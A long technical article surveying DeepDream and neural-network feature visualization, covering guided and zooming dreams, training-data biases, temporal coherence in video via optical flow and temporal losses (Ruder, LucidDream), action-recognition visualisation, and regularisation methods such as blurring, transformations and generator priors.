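Users control the result mostly by choosing the layer. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that lower layers tend to produce strokes and simple ornamental patterns, while higher layers bring out complex features or even whole objects. In the notebook, switching from module 4c to an early stage of module 3b enhances edges and textures in the sky photograph and makes it look a little like an impressionist painting.

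The post suggests that such pictures give a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's features are. That is a reasonable use if the pattern doesn't come from the photograph. *Convolutional neural networks applied to modification of images* (2024) describes an experiment that amplified one layer of Inception V3 at a time in a picture of the Aztec sun stone. One output contained spheres, and the paper infers that the layer had learned the concept of a sphere. But the stone is a carved disc full of circles, so any layer with some response to curves would have plenty to amplify. The inference would be safe only if the same layer also produced spheres from photographs without circles, or from noise.

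By late July 2015, Google had added a section called "Controlling dreams" to the notebook, which notebook.community's copy of the first version lacks. Users supply a second picture, the guide, and the code amplifies features found there. It first runs the guide through the network and stores its activations. At every position p of the image it then takes the list of activations across all channels, x_p, and compares it with the list y_q at every position q of the guide. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The new objective is

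L = Σ_p max_q (x_p · y_q)

and its gradient at position p is the best-matching list from the guide, where the ordinary objective would use the image's own activations.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels, with activations (1, 2) at some point in the image. The guide has activations (4, 0) at one position and (1, 3) at another. The dot products are 4 and 7, so DeepDream uses the second position and pushes the image in the direction (1, 3), which favours the second channel more strongly than the image's own (1, 2) does. Dot products also increase with the size of the activations. If the first guide position had activations of (10, 0), its dot product would be 10 and DeepDream would use it instead, even though it resembles the image less. A few very strong features in the guide can therefore dominate large parts of the result.

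*Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* reports that using a butterfly as the guide image produced grid-like patterns in black, orange and yellow at a lower layer, and wings, limbs and antennae at a higher one. A fire truck produced rectangles, curves and a reddish tinge at the lower layer, and truck-like parts at the higher one. The Introvert's *Guided Deep Dreams*, a user's report from July 28, 2015, found that the higher layers were still biased towards dogs, but that a carefully used guide could suppress this bias.

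### The zoom loop

The notebook also runs DeepDream repeatedly on its own output. After each run, it saves the result as a frame, crops it to the central 95% and enlarges the crop to full size for the next run. Played in order, the 100 frames give the impression of falling endlessly into the picture.

Each crop magnifies the image by 1/0.95, or about 5%. After n crops the total magnification is (1/0.95)ⁿ, which doubles in about 14 frames, reaches 10 after 45 and is about 169 after 100, or four seconds of video at 25 frames per second. By then the full width of the frame corresponds to a strip of the original photograph only 6 pixels wide, and the image has had 4,000 gradient steps. According to the notebook, the original image "becomes irrelevant", and random noise works just as well as a starting point.

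As the scene changes, some patterns appear more often than others, which the notebook describes as "suggestive of basins of attraction". In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a repeated process ends up in the same place. The comparison fits the one-pixel example, in which every starting point where the first neuron is ahead leads to the same winner. But the notebook presents this as an impression and includes no count of how many starting images lead to each pattern.

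A programmer's walk-through from July 9, Sohliloquies' *Diving Deeper Into Deep Dream* (2015), explains what the zoom contributes. Without it, new features appear for a while, but eventually the process only sharpens the ones already there. Enlarging the picture stretches them and opens gaps in which new ones can form. Other distortions work too, so the author tried several in place of the zoom:

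| Distortion between frames | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal enlargement in both directions | An endless zoom into a "sea of eyes" |
| Vertical stretch only | New imagery for 1,200 frames |
| Small random shift of each column, up or down | Stays close to the original image; more thin vertical features such as legs |
| Random shift of each column, down only | Larger changes, then convergence |
| Edge-detection filter | Moving edges; loss of colour |

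The network was the same each time. According to the author, legs appear because a thin vertical shape changes less than others when columns slide up and down, so it survives from one frame to the next. By the same reasoning, eyes may persist in the ordinary zoom partly because a round shape with rings inside it still looks like an eye when enlarged by 5%. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the table shows that the recurring patterns depend on the distortion as well as the network.

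Artists soon varied the other settings. In *Deepdream prototypes*, Kogan (2015) made animations that zoom in while alternating between layers. He also found some rarely seen motifs, such as chalice-like bowls, by enhancing different layers. UCreative's *Google Deep Dream is the trippiest thing in the internet* describes a video that starts from noise and moves to the next layer every 100 frames until it reaches the lowest. Others ran the code on filmed footage, where flicker between frames became a problem.

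Users gave the name "PuppySlug" to the slug-like dogs that filled many of the images. Mario Klingemann told Bailey he had found two ways out of "PuppySlug territory". He switched off some of the activations, which he called "neural lobotomy", and got interesting textures. He also trained his own networks. In February 2016, Tyka announced an exhibition of 29 works made with neural networks, at the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts in San Francisco (*Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, 2016).

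### Dumbbells with arms

*Inceptionism* also presented the pictures as a way to check what a network has learned. In its best-known example, Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for a single class, as Simonyan and colleagues had done, instead of for a whole layer. They started from noise and added the constraint that neighbouring pixels should be correlated, as they are in photographs. For one network, the images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell", and guessed that it might never have been shown one without an arm.

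The pictures are good evidence that arms raise that network's score for "dumbbell", because the constraint can't have supplied the arms. The same was true of the beetles in the work of Yosinski and colleagues.

They are much weaker evidence that the network depends on arms. An optimised image accumulates everything that raises the score, including cues the network could do without. The network might still recognise a dumbbell on a bare floor. The post doesn't report a test of this, or how many training photographs of dumbbells include an arm.

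One way to test whether a classifier relies on arms to recognise dumbbells would be to erase the arm from some real photographs and the dumbbell from others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains the logic with keyboards, which nearly always appear in photographs with monitors. If a classifier relies on the monitor, erasing it will lower the score for "keyboard", while erasing the keyboard will leave that score quite high.

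Later researchers have confirmed this kind of reliance for ImageNet classes other than dumbbells. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes classifiers that label a picture "hummingbird" when it shows a bird feeder and no bird. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) reports that, for most classes, accuracy falls rapidly as stronger noise is added to the parts of a photograph that should not matter to the label.

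*SpurLens* (2025) did test dumbbells, but in models that handle both text and images. For each class, it had GPT-4 propose 32 objects that might mislead a model, then looked for the one with the largest effect. For dumbbells, this was a kettlebell, a yoga block, a fitness tracker or floor tiles, depending on the model. Arms did not have the largest effect in any of the five models, but they may not have been among the 32 candidates. These models also differ greatly from a 2015 classifier, so the result can't establish what that network had learned.

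### Animals, buildings and the training data

According to the post, animals appeared in its cloud pictures because the network had learned mostly from images of animals. But dog breeds are only 12% of the contest's classes, and dogs take up far more than 12% of many DeepDream images, so something else must also be contributing.

In an essay on DeepDream's dogs, Hawranke and Scherffig attribute them to the classification task as well as the number of dog photographs. To tell a Yorkshire terrier from other small terriers, a network needs many features for fine differences between dogs, whereas a class with no close relatives needs fewer. The two causes are hard to separate because the contest's organisers added the dog photographs and the fine distinctions together in 2012.

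The objective probably exaggerates the bias further. Squaring gives the strongest features the largest push, and where features compete for the same pixels, one with a small lead can take over completely. A picture full of dogs is therefore a poor guide to how much of the layer responds to dogs. There was also a cause outside the method. In Business Insider's *Google released their AI dream code*, the programmer Samim Winiger explained that so many "puppyslugs" looked alike because most people were using the same network.

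The buildings are stronger evidence that the training data affects the images. The post made its pictures from pure noise with a GoogLeNet trained on Places, a collection of labelled scenes from MIT, and they showed elaborate buildings. *Sensory Optimization* likewise associates ImageNet with dogs and Places with arches and windows. The network has the same design as the one trained on ImageNet and the images started from noise, so neither the design nor a photograph can explain the buildings. When the process does start from a photograph, the photograph also influences what appears. Mordvintsev and colleagues note that horizon lines tend to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

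Other researchers had already compared networks trained on the two collections without optimising any images. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) trained one architecture separately on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of objects and 2.4 million Places photographs of scenes. It then ran both networks on about 208,000 photographs, roughly half from ImageNet and half from a collection of scenes, and looked at the 100 that activated each unit most. In an early layer, 55% of these came from ImageNet for the object-trained network and 47% for the scene-trained one. In a layer near the end, the figures were 78% and 24%.

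The kinds of object differ too. *Places* (2016) found that the last convolutional stage has more units for parts such as the heads of dogs and people in the ImageNet network, and more for beds, chairs and buildings in the Places network. The first layers are much less specific. *Deep Learning Features at Scale for Visual Place Recognition* (2017) found nearly the same edge and colour filters in a network trained to recognise places as in a standard ImageNet network, with larger differences in later layers. This agrees with DeepDream, where early layers produce strokes and textures, and the animals appear only in later layers.

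An even more direct test is to change the training data and see how the images change. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) took five classes, including school bus and tabby cat, whose optimised images did not look typical of the class. It moved the typical photographs from each into a new class and trained the network on the result. The neurons for the new classes then produced typical-looking images, while the neurons left with the unusual photographs produced images like the earlier odd ones. These images came from a different method with a learned prior, but they show that a unit's optimised image can depend on which photographs the unit learned from.

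Training a network on a subject did not always make DeepDream draw it. In the 2016 study of visual creativity, a network trained on photographs of cars produced car features. Klingemann's network, trained on album covers with "skull" as one of the categories, tended to turn any face into a skull. An email of July 23, 2015, published by Dynamicland, describes a less successful attempt with a network trained on pictures from Google Image Search to tell Boston Dynamics robots apart. The sender hoped to see the company's four-legged BigDog everywhere, but got only something vaguely robotic. The training set may have been too small, though the email doesn't give its size.

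The network may also have features for subjects that don't appear in the pictures. Mordvintsev told Bailey that he had recently gone back to the same network and found "a beautiful universe of patterns" by being more selective about what he amplified.

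## Applying the method to video: flicker, optical flow and temporal coherence (2015 to 2019)

### Why separate frames flicker

The simplest way to make a DeepDream video is to split a film into frames, run the program on each one and join the results. The resulting video flickers. A dog's face on a patch of wall may turn into a bird in the next frame, although the wall has hardly changed. *Blind Video Temporal Consistency via Deep Video Prior* (2020) calls this general fault temporal inconsistency, meaning that the same object has inconsistent visual content from frame to frame.

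The flicker comes from the feedback loop that Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrated with a cloud turning into a bird. When the network detects two patterns almost equally strongly, a little camera noise or movement can determine which one the loop amplifies.

Suppose a single pixel x feeds two neurons with activations a₁ = ReLU(2 + x) and a₂ = ReLU(2 − x), and the objective is DeepDream's half sum of squares. The gradient is a₁ − a₂ = 2x, so with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 1.2. Let x start at 0.01 in one frame and at −0.01 in the next:

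| Steps | x in the first frame | x in the second frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.77 |
| 29 | 1.98 | −1.98 | 3.96 |

After 29 steps the difference is almost 200 times as large as at the start. The first neuron now dominates one frame and the second dominates the other. DeepDream rescales its steps, which changes how fast the two frames diverge but not the direction each one moves in.

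Jitter makes things worse. The notebook draws new random shifts for every frame, so even two identical frames would come out slightly different.

### Blending and feedback in 2015

Programmers started working on flicker within days of the DeepDream code's release on July 1, 2015. One was Roelof Pieters, whose processed scene from *Fear and Loathing in Las Vegas* was going viral when Open Culture's *Watch Fear & Loathing in Las Vegas and 2001* (2015) reported on it. Lifehacker Australia reproduces the instructions for his program, which extracts 25 frames per second from a film, runs DeepDream on them in order, and recombines them with the sound. Before processing each frame, it blends in 0 to 50% of the previous one. Samim Winiger released a similar tool, DeepDream Animator, and made a music video with it, according to Popular Science's *deepdream animator turns videos nightmares you can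 watch*.

If p_t is the new frame of the film, y_{t−1} is the previous frame after dreaming, and b is the blending ratio, DeepDream starts from

x = (1 − b) p_t + b y_{t−1}

A small b can be enough to keep the old pattern, because the blend only has to put it ahead before gradient ascent amplifies it. In the example above, the first frame ended at 1.98 and the second started at −0.01. With b = 0.1, the second frame starts at 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 1.98 ≈ 0.19 instead. That is above zero, so gradient ascent favours the first neuron again.

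The extreme case is b = 1, where each frame starts from the previous output alone, as in the zoom loop. AI Art Online's *Gene Kogan* describes a video that explores this kind of feedback, and credits Mike Tyka with the first experiments. Setting b = 1 doesn't suit filmed footage, because DeepDream's objective contains no reference to the original picture, so the new frames of the film would not affect the output.

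Blending has two weaknesses. Patterns build up in still parts of the picture because those parts receive another round of gradient steps with every frame. Patterns also stay in the same place on the screen when the scene moves. If a camera pan shifts the scene by ten pixels, a face generated on a wall ends up ten pixels from where it should be, perhaps on a person standing in front of the wall.

On July 4, 2015, a programmer called drdaxxy (2015) posted code that deals with part of the second problem. It compares each frame of the original film with the previous one and uses the difference as a mask. The starting image keeps most of the previous dreamed frame where little has changed, and uses the new film frame where a lot has changed. This prevents old patterns from sticking to moving objects, but those objects start afresh each time, so they can still flicker. The code also leaves out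 jitter.

In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) made almost the opposite choice for a virtual-reality video. They used a blending ratio of 0.9 in moving areas and 0.1 in still ones, to stop patterns from saturating the still background. The two programs prioritise different problems, and neither choice of ratio alone can make a pattern move with the object underneath it.

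### Optical flow, warping and masks

To move patterns with the scene, a program needs an estimate of how the scene has moved, called optical flow. For each pixel, this gives the horizontal and vertical distances (u, v) that the point moves between two frames. The program computes the flow from the original film because the patterns in the dreamed frames may move independently of the scene.

Warping uses the flow to rearrange an image. For every pixel in the new frame, the program looks up where that point was in the old frame and copies the colour from there. If a row of dreamed pixels is 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 and everything in the scene moves one pixel to the right, the warped row is 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, so the bright spot stays on the same object.

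This fails where the old frame has nothing to copy. When a person walks across a room, each step uncovers some wall that was hidden before. The usual test for such regions compares the flow in both directions. Let ŵ be the backward flow at a pixel, which points to its position in the old frame, and w̃ the forward flow at that old position. If the two frames show the same point, going back and then forward should lead to where one started, so the two flows should add up to about zero. Ruder, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Artistic style transfer for videos*, mark a pixel as uncovered if

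|w̃ + ŵ|² > 0.01 (|w̃|² + |ŵ|²) + 0.5

Suppose a person walks to the right at five pixels per frame in front of a wall. For a pixel on the person, ŵ = (−5, 0) and w̃ = (5, 0), so the sum is zero and the pixel passes. For a piece of wall that has just come into view, ŵ = (0, 0) because the wall is still, but the same position in the old frame showed the person, so w̃ = (5, 0). The left side is 25 and the right side is 0.75, so the program marks the pixel as uncovered.

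A second mask covers motion boundaries, the edges between things that move differently. The program looks for places where the backward flow changes sharply from one pixel to the next:

|∇û|² + |∇v̂|² > 0.01 |ŵ|² + 0.002

∇û and ∇v̂ are the rates of change of the two flow components across the image. At a speed of five pixels per frame, the right side is about 0.25, so a jump of more than half a pixel in the flow between neighbouring pixels satisfies the inequality. Warping tends to distort the picture along these edges.

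### Starting from a warped frame

The two 2016 papers that brought optical flow into this kind of optimisation were about style transfer, a method Leon Gatys and colleagues had introduced in 2015 to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting. Like DeepDream, it changes an image by following gradients through a fixed classifier. The objective has two main parts. A content loss keeps the activations close to those of the photograph, and a style loss keeps the correlations between channels close to those of the painting. The correlations are averaged over the whole picture and don't depend on where each brushstroke is, so many different arrangements of strokes can satisfy the objective almost equally well. Frames that start from different random noise settle on different arrangements, which makes the video flicker.

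Anderson, Berg and colleagues (2016), in *DeepMovie*, compared three starting points on a clip from *The Empire Strikes Back*:

| Starting image for each frame | Result |
|---|---|
| The new frame of the film | Strokes in neighbouring frames have little or no apparent relationship |
| The previous painted frame | Strokes stay fixed to the screen, and characters seem to melt into the background when the camera pans |
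| The previous painted frame, warped along the flow | Strokes appear to move smoothly with the characters |

The objective was the same each time, so the improvement came from the starting point alone. Anderson and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for differing from the warped frame but had not implemented it.

The clip also has flashes of laser fire, which violate the usual optical flow assumption that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. Anderson and colleagues thought the results still looked reasonable, although the flashes themselves were partly lost. They also pointed out that some variation between frames can be part of the artistic effect, so the steadiest video isn't necessarily the best.

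### Ruder's temporal loss

Ruder and colleagues used warped starting frames too, and did add a penalty. Let x be the image under optimisation, ω the previous painted frame after warping, and D the number of colour values in the image. The temporal loss is

L_temporal = (1/D) Σ_k c_k (x_k − ω_k)²

where c_k is 0 in uncovered regions and at motion boundaries and 1 everywhere else. The total loss to minimise is

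L = α L_content + β L_style + γ L_temporal

where α, β and γ set the weight of each part.

The temporal term reduces how much a pixel changes between frames. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.8 in the warped frame, and the content and style losses together amount to (x − 0.2)², which is lowest at 0.2. Adding a temporal term of 3(x − 0.8)² moves the minimum to x = (0.2 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.65, so the pixel changes by 0.15 instead of 0.6. If the pixel lies in an uncovered region, c is 0, so the temporal term disappears and the minimum is again 0.2.

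This loss looks back only one frame. If a person walks past a painted wall, the strokes on the wall are gone by the time it reappears, and new ones take their place. Ruder and colleagues therefore added a long-term version, which also compares the image with earlier frames. For each pixel it uses only the most recent of these frames in which that point was visible:

c_long(j) = max( c(j) − Σ_{k<j} c(k), 0 )

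Here c(j) is the ordinary mask between the current frame and the one j frames back, and the sum runs over the more recent frames on the list. Suppose the program uses the frames 1, 2 and 4 back.

| Pixel | c(1), c(2), c(4) | c_long(1), c_long(2), c_long(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Wall that has been visible throughout | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wall hidden 1 and 2 frames ago, but visible 4 frames ago | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

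Choosing the most recent match matters because flow estimates get less accurate as frames get further apart. In a scene from *Miss Marple*, Ruder and colleagues looked 1, 10, 20 and 40 frames back, and the background stayed the same after a person had walked past. With the short-term loss alone, the background looked very different after the person had passed.

The painted pictures had less contrast near their edges, and when the camera moved strongly, these dull areas drifted towards the centre and stayed there. The remedy was to go through the video at least ten times, alternately forwards and backwards, with 100 steps per frame in each pass.

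They measured flicker on five scenes from Sintel, an animated film for which the true optical flow is known. They rendered each scene in six styles, warped each frame back along the true flow, and computed the mean squared difference from the previous frame, leaving out newly uncovered regions. The table gives this error multiplied by 1,000, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Method | alley_2 | bandage_2 | market_6 | ambush_5 | ambush_6 |
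|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from random noise | 19 | 18 | 23 | 27 | 37 |
| Start from the previous painted frame | 10 | 4.1 | 14 | 18 | 28 |
| Start from the previous painted frame, warped | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 12 |
| Temporal loss | 0.61 | 0.84 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 12 |

Warping the starting frame accounts for most of the improvement. The temporal loss reduces the remaining error by more than half in alley_2 but hardly at all in the two ambush scenes. These contain very large movements, so the flow estimates are often wrong, and the loss then pulls pixels towards the wrong values. In one close-up, this damaged the tip of a moving sword, and the optimisation only partly repaired it.

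The measure is a good test of flicker but not of quality, since a plain grey video would get a perfect score of zero. Ruder and colleagues left it to viewers to judge how the videos look.

The method was also faster. A frame of 1,024 by 436 pixels took eight to ten minutes when started from random noise, but about three minutes when started from the warped previous frame and optimised with the temporal loss.

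Later methods trained a network in advance instead of optimising the frames of each new video. Ruder, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2017), in *Artistic style transfer for videos and spherical images*, trained a network that receives the warped previous frame as an extra input. *Characterizing and Improving Stability in Neural Style Transfer* (2017) used the temporal loss only during training, so its network needs no optical flow when it processes a new video.

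### LucidDream

Moniz, Kang and Póczos (2019), in *LucidDream*, brought the temporal losses to DeepDream. They also wanted to choose what appears in the picture, which had often been a matter of trial and error. In place of a layer, they maximise the squared logit of a chosen class, such as cockroach or starfish. Written as a loss to minimise, this is

L_c = −S_c²

If the logit starts negative, the easiest way to increase its square is to make it more negative, which moves the picture away from the class.

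Using a logit also means running the whole classifier, including the last layers, which accept only images of 224 by 224 pixels. LucidDream therefore cuts each frame into tiles of this size. It first shifts the frame to put a random point in the corner, wrapping it round at the edges as jitter does, then cuts as many whole tiles as fit. The leftover strips get no update in that round. Because the random point changes each time, every part of the frame is equally likely to fall in a strip, and no permanent seams appear.

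The leftover area depends on the size of the frame, although Moniz and colleagues describe it as small. Frames in their Sintel clip are 1,024 by 436 pixels, which leaves room for only one row of four tiles. The tiles cover 45% of the frame, so more than half of it gets no update in any one round.

The full loss for a frame is

L = α L_c + β L_st + γ L_lt

The short-term loss, L_st, has the same form as Ruder's and compares each frame with the one before it. The long-term loss, L_lt, compares each frame with those 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 frames earlier, using the most recent match for each pixel. At 25 frames per second, 32 frames last about 1.3 seconds, so a wall that stays hidden for longer gets new patterns when it reappears. The formula contains both losses, but the published settings use one at a time. With α fixed at 10,000, the short-term version has β = 300 and γ = 0, and the long-term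 version has β = 0 and γ = 1,000.

For each frame of a video, the procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the optical flow, in both directions, between this frame and the earlier frames that the loss uses. Compute the masks for uncovered regions and motion boundaries.
2. If this is the first frame, or if the mask marks at least 85% of it as inconsistent with the frame before, set k = 12. Otherwise set k = 30.
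3. Choose a random origin and cut the frame into tiles.
4. Update each tile k times to lower the loss L.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been k random origins.
6. Save the result, and use it as a reference for later frames.

Because k sets both the number of random origins and the number of updates per tile, raising it from 12 in the first frame to 30 in later frames increases the maximum number of updates at each tile position about sixfold, from 12 × 12 = 144 to 30 × 30 = 900. Moniz and colleagues call this "over-hallucination".

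The extra updates are for newly uncovered regions. Where a point was visible before, the class objective adds patterns and the temporal loss pulls the pixels towards a frame that already has them. In an uncovered region the mask switches the temporal loss off, so the class objective alone has to build the patterns from the plain footage. After only 144 updates they are weaker than the patterns around them, and a pale patch follows every moving object. More updates give them time to reach the same strength. Style transfer has less trouble with this because its content and style losses together determine how a finished region should look. DeepDream has no such target, and adding a content loss would work directly against the objective of changing what the network detects.

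The appendix to *LucidDream* is inconsistent about where the optimisation starts. In its explanation of the extra updates, visible regions start from the previous dreamed frame, but in its list of settings, the whole frame starts from the original footage. Uncovered regions are at a disadvantage in both cases, so the argument still holds.

One might expect 900 updates per frame to bury the scene in cockroaches. The temporal loss prevents this in the visible regions, as a one-pixel calculation shows. Suppose the class objective pushes a pixel upwards with a constant strength g, and the temporal loss is β(x − ω)². The two forces balance at

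x = ω + g/(2β)

With a constant gradient of g = 6 and β = 300, the pixel ends up 0.01 above its value in the previous frame, however many updates it gets. With β = 3, the difference is 1, and it adds up from frame to frame. Real gradients aren't constant, but the published effects are consistent with this. When Moniz and colleagues set β to 3, the patterns grew steadily more intense until they filled the whole image. They present this as a deliberate effect, which they call "decay".

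This protection disappears at a shot change. Almost nothing in the new frame matches the old one, so the mask switches the temporal loss off nearly everywhere, and the class objective runs unchecked for 900 updates. Hallucinated patterns then fill almost the whole frame, and the temporal loss carries them into later frames. Resetting k to 12 treats the new shot like the start of a new video. Moniz and colleagues chose the 85% threshold because it worked well in practice.

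Another of their effects adds a loss without the masks, which compares the image with the warped previous frame at every pixel, including those in uncovered regions. Warping has no correct value to copy there, so the patterns of an object that has just moved away remain as a visible trail along its path, which the masks would otherwise prevent.

The evidence for LucidDream consists of videos and stills, including three versions of a 50-frame Sintel clip, one processed frame by frame, one with the short-term loss and one with the long-term loss. Moniz and colleagues report no measurements of flicker and no viewer ratings. They could have used Ruder's error measure, since Sintel comes with its true optical flow. They would also have needed to measure how strong the patterns are, because a method that barely changes the film would also flicker very little. The examples make it plausible that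 the losses reduce flicker, but they don't show by how much, or whether looking back 32 frames is better than looking back one.

More recent text-to-video systems mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into video and often work on a compressed version of all the frames together. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Optical-Flow Guided Prompt Optimization for Coherent Video Generation* that many of these models still struggled with temporal consistency. They used the optical flow between generated frames to guide the models towards realistic motion.

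### Networks that take motion as an input

The network in all these videos was an image classifier that processed one frame at a time. The patterns move because the optical flow moves them, so they can't show what a network has learned about motion. Finding that out requires visualising a network trained on video.

Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, did this with a two-stream network, a design from *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2014). One stream takes a still frame and the other optical flow over a series of frames. Unlike in LucidDream, flow is part of the network's input, and the optimisation can change it. The network had learned to recognise the actions in UCF101, a set of clips of 101 human activities such as archery and playing the flute. In the version they mainly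 studied, the two streams merge in the last convolutional layer, so a channel there can respond to a combination of appearance and motion.

They started with random noise in both inputs and ran backpropagation from the chosen channel down both streams. This gave one gradient for the picture and another for the motion, and they updated the two together. The objective was

a_c(x) / (ρ² â_c) − λ R(x)

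where a_c is the activation of channel c summed over all positions, ρ is the size of the receptive field, â_c is the channel's highest activation on a set of real videos, and R is the penalty. Dividing by ρ² and â_c puts different channels on a similar scale.

The penalty includes a limit on extreme values and a version of total variation that extends to time:

R_TV = Σ [ κ ( (∇_x x)² + (∇_y x)² ) + χ (∇_t x)² ]

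The first part is ordinary total variation within a frame, and the second penalises differences at the same pixel between one frame and the next. The number χ (chi) sets the strength of this second penalty. As with the stripes and the ramp in the earlier row of pixels, a pixel that alternates between 0 and 1 over four frames has nine times the penalty of one that rises gradually from 0 to 1. A high χ favours motion that changes slowly, while at χ = 0 the network alone determines the timing.

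Feichtenhofer and colleagues varied this setting to compare visualisations of the same channel. One channel seemed to respond to billiards. With a strong penalty on change over time, the picture showed coloured blobs and the motion input showed round shapes moving in straight lines. Without the penalty, the motion burst out in several directions, like balls scattering when the cue ball hits them. The picture also changed, although its own penalty stayed the same, and now included a dark spot surrounded by skin colour that might be a head.

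A second channel seemed to respond to people playing the tabla, a pair of hand drums. With strong penalties on change across both space and time, it produced a skin-coloured blob and sideways motion in the same place, possibly a drummer's moving head. Without the penalty on change over time, the picture emphasised the drums and hands, and the motion input vibrated rapidly where the hands would strike.

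Feichtenhofer and colleagues concluded that such channels combine appearance with motion instead of detecting each separately. The match between the positions of the hands and the vibration supports this. The change in the billiards picture is weaker evidence, because a different random start can also change the image. A direct test would be to pair the blobs with the wrong motion and check whether the activation drops.

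Not every channel belonged to one action. Two channels seemed useful for both yo-yos and nunchucks, and others for several ball sports.

They also inferred that channels tolerate differences in speed. One channel in an earlier layer produced blobs moving upwards at every setting of χ. Only the amount of motion changed, and all the versions activated the channel strongly. Such tolerance would help a network recognise running at any speed. The images show that the channel responds to several speeds, but not how its activation varies between them. Playing the same clip faster and slower could measure this.

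The class images may explain the network's mistakes. The network labelled 15% of the cello videos as violin. The optimised inputs for the two classes differed mainly in the angle of the instrument, and this angle was less distinctive in the mislabelled videos. The network most often confused brushing teeth and shaving. The optimised inputs for both classes showed a face with a straight object moving near it, without the details that distinguish a toothbrush from a razor.

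The network recognised more than 90% of the videos of people applying eye make-up and of people applying lipstick, although the two look very similar. The optimised inputs showed that it used moving eyes as evidence for lipstick. Feichtenhofer and colleagues suggest that people in the training videos kept their eyes still while putting on eye make-up and moved them while putting on lipstick. As with the dumbbells' arms, the network may not need this cue. The researchers did not test whether it would still recognise lipstick in a video where the eyes stay still.

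## Making the images readable: penalties, transformations and learned priors (2015 to 2019)

By 2017, researchers had tried many ways of keeping noise out of optimised images, and *Feature Visualization* arranged them on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from unconstrained ascent to a search through real photographs. With a weak constraint, almost everything in the image is there because it raises the activation, but much of it may be noise that never occurs in a photograph. A strong constraint makes the image look realistic, but some of what it shows may come from the constraint instead of the network.

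| Constraint | Limit on the image | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Noise dominates |
| Frequency penalty | Little fine detail | Real edges and textures suffer too |
| Random transformations | Must still activate the unit when slightly shifted, resized or turned | Works best alongside other constraints |
| Learned prior | Must resemble the output of a model of natural images | Some details may come from the model |
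| Dataset examples | Must be a real photograph | Hard to separate objects that often appear together |

### Blurring and other frequency penalties

Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and others only a couple of pixels wide. The strength of each wave is its Fourier coefficient, and finer waves have a higher frequency. Noise in optimised images is mostly high-frequency, so the obvious remedy is to weaken the finest waves. Penalising total variation does this, and so does blurring the image between steps, as Yosinski and colleagues did.

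Suppose the blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, along a row. This is how much of each wave remains:

| Width of one full wave | After one blur | After ten blurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 50% | 0.1% |
| 8 pixels | 85% | 21% |
| 32 pixels | 99% | 91% |

Olah and colleagues point out that blurring amounts to an L2 penalty on the Fourier coefficients, with a heavier weight for higher frequencies. A penalty of ½λc² on a coefficient c has the gradient λc, so each gradient descent step of size η multiplies c by (1 − ηλ). Blurring also multiplies each coefficient by a fixed factor, which is smaller for higher frequencies.

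A sharp edge also contains fine waves, so blurring softens it too. The same blur turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, ¼, ¾, 1, whether the edge is noise or what the unit responds to. The picture for a unit that detects fine texture may therefore be misleadingly smooth. In 2016 Mike Tyka used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of a similar colour and so smooths either side of an edge without blurring across it. Olah and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement.

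### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

DeepDream already shifted the image at random before each step. Olah and colleagues also resized and rotated it. In effect, the objective becomes the average activation over many slightly different versions of the image,

E_τ [ a(τ(x)) ]

where τ is a random transformation and E_τ stands for the average over all of them.

In an image 128 pixels wide, rotating by 5 degrees moves a point at the edge by about 5.6 pixels, and enlarging by 5% moves it by 3.2. Stripes two pixels wide then no longer line up with the pixels where they had their effect, while an eye 40 pixels across still covers mostly the same area. Jitter shifts a noise pattern without altering it, so a pattern that works in every position can survive any amount of jitter, but rotation and resizing distort the pattern itself.

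According to Olah and colleagues, even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a constraint on high frequencies. Transformations also require very few assumptions about what the picture should look like. However, they probably make real features that depend on exact alignment appear weaker than they should.

### Generator networks as learned priors

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a second network, the generator, which, unlike a penalty on high-frequency patterns, contains information about what a dog or a lamp looks like. The generator turns a list of numbers, called the code, into an image. Their method optimises the code instead of the pixels and keeps the weights of both networks fixed.

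The generator came from earlier work by Dosovitskiy and Brox. They recorded one layer's activations as photographs passed through CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, and trained the generator to reconstruct the photographs from those activations. Its output had to match the original photograph both in its pixels and in the activations it produced in a classifier. The generator was also trained to fool a discriminator, a network learning to tell generated images from real ones, as in generative adversarial networks (GANs).

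To visualise a unit, the program repeats these steps:

1. Run the code y through the generator G to get an image, G(y).
2. Run the image through the classifier and read off the unit's activation, a(G(y)).
3. Run backpropagation from the unit to the pixels, and on through the generator to the code.
4. Change the code to increase a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005.
5. Clip each number in the code to between 0 and three standard deviations, as measured on real photographs.

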